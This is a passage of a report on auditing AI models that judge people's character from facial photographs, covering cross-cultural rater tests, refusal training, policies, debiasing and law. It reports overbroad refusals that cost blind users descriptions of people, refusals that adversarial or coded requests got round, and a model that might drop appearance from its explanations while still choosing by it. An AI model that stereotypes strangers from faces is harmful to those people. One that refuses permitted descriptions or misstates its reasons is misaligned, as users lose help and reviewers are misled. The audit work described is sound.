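where a and b describe the rater's habits. A rater with a high a uses the ends of the scale, and one with a high b gives everyone high marks. The size of the error depends on how well the rater knows the group's consensus and how hard the face is to judge. The consensus is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the face, with different weights for each group, so the method can also predict ratings of new faces. It estimates the number of groups from the data.

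In the One Million Impressions ratings, which came mostly from White Americans, the method found eight groups for "trustworthy" and seven for "dominant". Allowing several groups raised the variance explained from 29% to 34% for trustworthiness and from 33% to 41% for dominance. The typical prediction error fell only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19 for trustworthiness and from 0.22 to 0.20 for dominance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

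Some of the eight groups may reflect ways of using the scale that the model does not fully capture, so they should not be read as eight American cultures of trust. The method also found seven groups for "long hair" and five for hair colour, about which people presumably agree. The number of groups also depends on the model's assumptions. In separate data on leadership, it fell to one when Gürkan and Suchow held one of the rating habits constant, and it rose to ten when they treated all raters as equally knowledgeable. The leadership groups also did not clearly match demographic categories.

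The method is still useful for checking whether an average combines groups that really disagree. An auditor could estimate the groups from half of the faces and test whether they disagree in the same way about the other half. If they do, the auditor should compare the model with each group separately, because it may match one group well and another hardly at all.

### How to test whose impressions a model follows

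A sound test needs faces and raters from several cultures, with every rater judging every set of faces. The raters should live in the countries they represent. Expressions, lighting and backgrounds should match across the sets of photographs, since Song and colleagues' results show how easily smiles can create an apparent racial difference. Trait words should come from the way people in each culture describe faces, or the test may miss impressions that matter in one country but have no common English name.

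The auditor then has to correct for differences in reliability, which can make a model seem to match one group better than another. Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.70 with the average of 20 American raters and at 0.64 with the average of 20 Chinese raters. If single-rater reliability is 0.2 in the American group and 0.1 in the Chinese group, the highest correlations to expect are 0.91 and 0.83. Dividing each observed correlation by its limit gives about 0.77 for both groups, so the model no longer seems closer to the American raters. This is a realistic concern, because both Song and colleagues and Wang, Quinn and colleagues found less agreement among their Asian raters.

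Another difficulty is that the two cultures' averages are themselves closely related. If they correlate at 0.8, a model that copied American opinion exactly would still correlate at 0.8 with Chinese opinion. Regression can separate the two. With all ratings standardised and corrected for noise, the weight on American opinion is

(r₁ − 0.8 × r₂) / (1 − 0.8²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the model's correlations with American and Chinese opinion. If these are 0.75 and 0.70, the weight is 0.53 on American opinion and, with the two correlations swapped, 0.28 on Chinese opinion. A small difference between the correlations can therefore conceal a clear leaning. The estimate will be most precise for traits and faces on which the cultures disagree, such as how responsible middle-aged Asian men look.

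Prompt language should be tested separately because a model may draw on different training text when it answers in Chinese. The auditor could ask an American model and a Chinese model the same questions in both languages. If both models' ratings move closer to those of Chinese raters when the prompt is in Chinese, language is probably responsible. If each model's ratings stay close to those of raters from its own country in both languages, the difference more likely comes from how developers trained the models. The test would need several models from each country, since any two models differ in many other ways.

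Ratings can differ between languages because of the translation rather than culture. Song and colleagues noticed that their Chinese word for "attractive" can also describe how good and kindly a person looks. They repeated the test with a word that meant only "good-looking", and the difference between Chinese and American raters remained. An auditor should likewise try several translations and include a question about something visible, such as age. If a model's age estimates also change with the language, some of the change in its trustworthiness ratings may be unrelated to culture.

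Asking a model how people in China would rate a face tests its predictions of Chinese opinion, not the impressions it gives by default. A model might predict that opinion accurately and still give every user in China an American impression by default, so the auditor should first run the test without naming a country.

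## Acting on the results: refusals, corrections and law

When an audit finds that a model judges character from faces, its developer can train it to refuse such requests, try to remove the impressions it forms, or restrict what customers do with it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model (a deployer) can usually only change the instructions or stop sending photographs, which is the only certain way to keep a face from influencing the answer. Regulators can ban a use or attach legal duties to it.

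### Training a model to refuse

When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4, it chose to have the model refuse requests for "ungrounded inferences" about people. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) defines these as inferences that the image and text do not justify, such as an answer to "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?" Outside testers found that early versions frequently produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and then explain the choice. Open questions also caused problems. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a synthetic picture, the model focused on her weight.

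OpenAI turned the testers' prompts into training examples. For a photograph with the question "What is this person's personality type?", the desired answer was a one-line apology. In OpenAI's internal tests after this training, the model refused every request for an ungrounded inference. OpenAI called this a conservative approach and hoped that later models could answer low-risk questions about people.

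OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives scores for how often three later models refused properly, where 1 would mean always. The adversarial requests were attempts to get around the refusal.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 | 0.81 |

So o4-mini failed on nearly one adversarial request in five.

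These figures are of little help with current models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced new image tests for hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-5, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and on its September 2026 model, in the vision section of *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). None of the six categories concerns judging character. A model could score perfectly on all of them and still rate strangers' honesty, so an auditor needs a separate test for that.

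The ChatGPT agent passed all ten manual tests of whether it would refuse to make high-stakes decisions, such as those about employment or credit, that relied on highly sensitive personal data. Ten tests are too few to establish much, because a model that failed one time in four would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's first report on that family of models, tested for differences between groups. The researchers used photographs labelled by skin tone and apparent gender and asked questions such as what level of education a person had. The models made ungrounded inferences when prompted, but the researchers saw no consistent tendency to make more of them about one group. Equal rates can hide a bias in the answers themselves. A model might guess the education of 60 people out of 100 in each of two groups, but mostly guess "university" for one group and "high school"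 for the other.

### Why impressions survive refusal

Refusal training teaches a model to recognise and decline a kind of request. The model can still associate faces with traits, and this can affect its answer to any request it doesn't recognise as that kind. This would explain why GPT-4o refused VisBias's multiple-choice questions about individuals but filled in forms in stereotyped ways.

In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o also chose which of two strangers was more likely to be a serial killer, a question hardly different from OpenAI's own example of one to refuse. Gürkan and colleagues obtained trait ratings from all three chat models through the companies' paid developer interfaces. They also note that a third-party app, FacialAnalyzer, stayed publicly available after OpenAI said it no longer enabled personal judgments from faces. They don't report how often the models refused,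 so it is unclear from their study whether refusals were rare or easy to overcome.

Ordinary requests are the bigger problem. A recruiter may upload five applications with photographs and ask whom to interview, without mentioning trustworthiness or asking for any other ungrounded inference. Training the model to refuse every such request would block a legitimate task without changing the traits it associates with faces.

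Models can also refuse questions that they should answer. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the ChatGPT agent did worse than o3 on questions that contained enough information for a correct answer. OpenAI attributes most of those errors to mistaken refusals. A refusal test should therefore include harmless questions, such as whether the person is wearing glasses.

### What refusal cost blind users

Be My Eyes, an app for people who are blind or have low vision, began testing descriptions written by GPT-4 in March 2023. Nearly 200 people took part in the pilot. By September there were 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. According to OpenAI, the testers repeatedly asked to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

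OpenAI blurred faces and switched off descriptions of people, though users still got descriptions of their surroundings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which relays a New York Times report. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that the company was unsure whether its chatbot might say inappropriate things about faces, such as comments on someone's gender or emotional state.

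Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) described the result as "frustrating and disappointing" for blind users. Without descriptions of faces, they found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs, and the app sometimes failed to process pictures of people. Be My Eyes stressed that it wanted the app to describe people, not identify them. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was designing safeguards to let the app describe faces without naming anyone.

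Much of this loss came from refusing too broadly. A blind user who hears that a man has grey hair and is smiling learns something a sighted person could see, but hearing that he looks trustworthy adds only an impression. Developers can therefore allow descriptions of visible features and refuse judgments of character without depriving blind users of much reliable information.

That line is harder to maintain when people ask about themselves. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes how Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses Be My Eyes to assess her own appearance, and raises the question of what happens when the model has learned conventional standards of beauty. The user wants to know how others will see her, so an impression is relevant. The model should present it as a prediction of other people's reactions, though it may predict how people would react in a culture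 other than the one she lives in.

### What the companies' policies forbid

Usage policies bind the customer, not the model. The table gives the rules closest to trait attribution from faces in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Company | Rule closest to judging character from a face | Rule on hiring |
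|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data | A human must review high-stakes actions |
| Anthropic | No scoring people's trustworthiness without notifying them or getting their consent | A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the applicant must know that AI produced it |
| Google | No specific rule; no use of biometrics without legally required consent | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision |

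OpenAI's rule is the broadest and seems to cover a trustworthiness score from a photograph whether or not the person consents. Anthropic's rule mentions trustworthiness but could allow a score if the person consents, and its wording could mean that notifying them is enough. Neither rule mentions faces and character together. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide for developers who send pictures to Claude, warns that Claude refuses to name people in images, but its list of limitations doesn't mention judging their character.

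OpenAI also bars anyone from predicting a person's risk of committing a crime solely from personal traits or profiling, and Anthropic bars using its models to make or suggest any decisions in criminal justice.

The policies also restrict auditors. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing its safeguards, though it allows model evaluation and benchmarking, subject to its limits on training rival models. Anthropic prohibits bypassing its guardrails without prior authorisation. An outside auditor wanting to repeat the VisBias test with coded questions should get written permission first.

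All three companies rely on human review for hiring, which is a weak safeguard here because the reviewer sees the same face. Suppose that a model recommends the more competent-looking of two equal candidates 97% of the time and that a reviewer working alone would choose that candidate 63% of the time. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the recommendations without much thought and decides the rest independently, the competent-looking candidate wins

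0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 63% ≈ 90%

of the time. A reviewer who never sees the photographs would be a better check.

### Changing what the model has learned

A correction should change the model's judgments rather than its willingness to state them. Wolfe, Hausladen, Gulati, Lehr and their colleagues measured impressions without trying to remove them, so their audits can show where a correction might work but not how well it would work.

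The most direct method is to curate the training data. A developer would search the captions for words that attribute character to the people pictured, delete or rewrite those captions, retrain the model and repeat the audit. Balancing the captions instead, so that they call each racial group "trustworthy" equally often, might close a demographic gap. But the model could still learn to associate smiling with honesty, and it would then fail any standard that rules out character judgments from faces.

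Wolfe and colleagues found that only CLIP models trained on the largest set of captions judged trustworthiness much as people do, which gives some reason to expect filtering captions to work. But comparing datasets of different sizes does not test filtering, because a small dataset lacks many things besides descriptions of character. Shrinking the dataset would also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. For chat models, filtering captions may not be enough, because they also learn from novels and news articles that describe faces.

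A cheaper method leaves the model's training alone and removes a trait direction from its embeddings. In CLIP, the developer can subtract the embedding of "a photo of someone who is devious" from that of "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u. For a face with embedding x, the corrected embedding is

x′ = x − (x · u) u

where x · u is the same sum of products as in cosine similarity. In two dimensions, take u = (0.6, 0.8) and a face at (5, 0). Then x · u = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, and the corrected face is at

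(5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The face's new trait score is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0. Every other face also gets zero, so both the impression and any demographic gap disappear from this score.

Differences between faces can remain along other caption directions after the correction removes u. If another direction has a cosine similarity of c with u, a share of 1 − c² of any difference along that direction remains. For example, if the direction for "reliable" against "unreliable" has a similarity of 0.7 with u, about half of the difference remains (1 − 0.49 = 0.51), although "reliable" means nearly the same as "trustworthy". If the direction for smiling has a similarity of 0.6, the correction removes 36% of the difference between smiling and unsmiling faces, which an app for blind users needs to describe. A developer can remove more directions to reduce the differences that remain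 along synonyms, but each removal risks losing more information about visible features.

An auditor therefore has to test trait words that the developer did not use, calculate neutral-baseline scores as well as opposites scores, and check ordinary image descriptions. Removing a direction also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of a commercial chat model do not have. Such a model combines the picture with text through many layers, so subtracting one direction may not remove an impression from its answers.

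### Telling the model to ignore the face, or not showing it

Any deployer can add an instruction to disregard appearance, but existing results give mixed hints about whether that works. Choi and colleagues asked for an "objective" description and still found differences between groups, but they did not test a prompt without that word for comparison. Lehr and colleagues instead told models to rely on their instincts. When Haodong Chen and colleagues changed the instructions and answer format, GPT-5's gender gap in education reversed, so prompts can have a large effect that is hard to predict.

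A deployer can measure the effect by running the same pairs of candidates under three conditions: with photographs, with photographs and the instruction, and without photographs. Each résumé should appear equally often with each face. Suppose the model picks the competent-looking candidate 97% of the time in the first condition, 80% in the second and 50% in the third, where it has only the résumés. The instruction has removed

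(97 − 80) / (97 − 50) ≈ 36%

of the face's effect. If the second figure were 40%, the model would be overcorrecting, and faces would still be influencing its choices. The written explanations are no substitute for this test, because a model could stop mentioning appearance and go on choosing the same people.

Withholding the photograph needs no such test, provided that the model never receives it. Pictures can reach a model inside a PDF résumé or on a profile page that an AI agent opens. Another model may also turn the photograph into a text description, such as "a confident young woman", that conveys an impression of the face. Where an employer needs a photograph to confirm identity, a separate system can make that check and pass on only the result. Withholding the photograph removes bias from faces, but other bias can remain because a name in the text may still reveal gender or ethnicity.

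HireVue took a similar step with video. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's assessments. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, saying that visual analysis added little to its software's analysis of their words. It continued to assess what applicants said, so accent and speech recognition remained possible sources of bias.

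### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not specifically ban judging character from a face. Article 5 bans certain practices, which OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* summarises for customers. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which are legal but carry duties. The table shows how each relevant provision applies to a trustworthiness score from a photograph.

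| Provision | What it covers | Does it cover the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction (banned) | Predicting whether someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Yes, if the score serves as the prediction |
| Emotion recognition (banned at work and in education) | Inferring emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Probably not, unless the system also infers emotions |
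| Biometric categorisation (banned) | Inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | No, because character is not on the list |
| Social scoring (banned) | Scoring people over time in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Usually not, for a single rating |
| Hiring (high-risk) | Filtering applications and evaluating candidates | Yes |

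The word "solely" limits the ban on crime prediction. A shop that flagged visitors as likely thieves from their faces alone would be close to a typical case of what the ban covers. Police who already had objective evidence linking a suspect to a crime would have more freedom to use software as support.

Emotion recognition is the least certain case. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes inferring "intentions" from biometric data, and a person looks trustworthy largely by seeming to mean well. But the ban refers only to emotions. A vendor could argue that trustworthiness is a lasting trait, not an emotion. That argument would be much weaker if the product also scored applicants' enthusiasm or nervousness.

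The ban on biometric categorisation has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired sets of images, which should cover auditors sorting test faces by race.

The Act is most useful in hiring, because Annex III covers hiring tools whatever method they use. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the system, state its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it. These duties do not forbid face-based scores, but the duty to state accuracy could show that such a score is inaccurate if regulators insist on accuracy about the applicant and refuse to accept agreement with human raters.

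The bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Until December 2027, an employer in the EU who scores applicants' trustworthiness from photographs may therefore be subject to neither the bans nor the high-risk duties, although data-protection and discrimination law still apply.

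### Rules in the United States

American rules come mostly from states and cities and focus on consent. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to tell applicants that AI may analyse their video interview, explain how it works and what general characteristics it uses, and get their consent. Maryland requires employers to get a signed waiver before using facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview. Neither law requires evidence that the analysis predicts anything about the applicant.

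Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has more force because people can sue under it. A company needs written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over measurements that software extracts from them. A tool that stores each face as a list of numbers therefore carries more legal risk than a chat model that only describes a picture, though the legal line between the two is unsettled.

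Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer who uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor compare how often it selects people by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. In the earlier shortlist example, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations in trustworthiness scores gives a ratio of 6.7 / 15.9 ≈ 0.42, and a gap of 0.2 gives 8.9 / 12.5 ≈ 0.71. The city sets no minimum ratio, but federal guidelines from 1978 used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for adverse impact, and both ratios are below it. A tool with equal selection rates would do well in this audit even if its scores were worthless.

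An employer cannot fix a bad ratio by adding points to one group's scores, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting employment test results by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the score is based on faces, the employer can avoid the problem by not using the photograph.

### An audit checklist

1. Decide whether the scores are supposed to forecast viewers' impressions or describe character, and choose the standard for failure before seeing results. For claims about character, ask for evidence that does not come from faces.
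2. Get permission for any test that the provider's policy restricts. Elicit impressions both directly and through an indirect task, vary the order of the options, offer "the photograph does not show this" as an answer, and record refusals for each group.
3. Compare the model with people who rated the same faces. Report how reliable their ratings are, and check both the order and the level of the model's scores.
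4. Test for exaggeration with faces that differ by a known amount, then test decisions with and without the photograph.
5. Use matched or counterfactual faces to isolate race, gender and age, and check that expression, lighting and attractiveness have not changed too.
6. Report the size and uncertainty of each gap, including gaps for combinations such as Black women, and correct for the number of traits tested.
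7. Repeat the comparison with raters from the countries where people will use the product, and in the languages they will use.
8. Remove the photograph if the task does not need it. Otherwise, apply a correction and repeat steps 2 to 7 with new faces and new trait words, checking that the model can still describe visible features.
9. Check the law wherever the product will operate, keep the prompts and model version with the results, and run the audit again when the provider updates the model.
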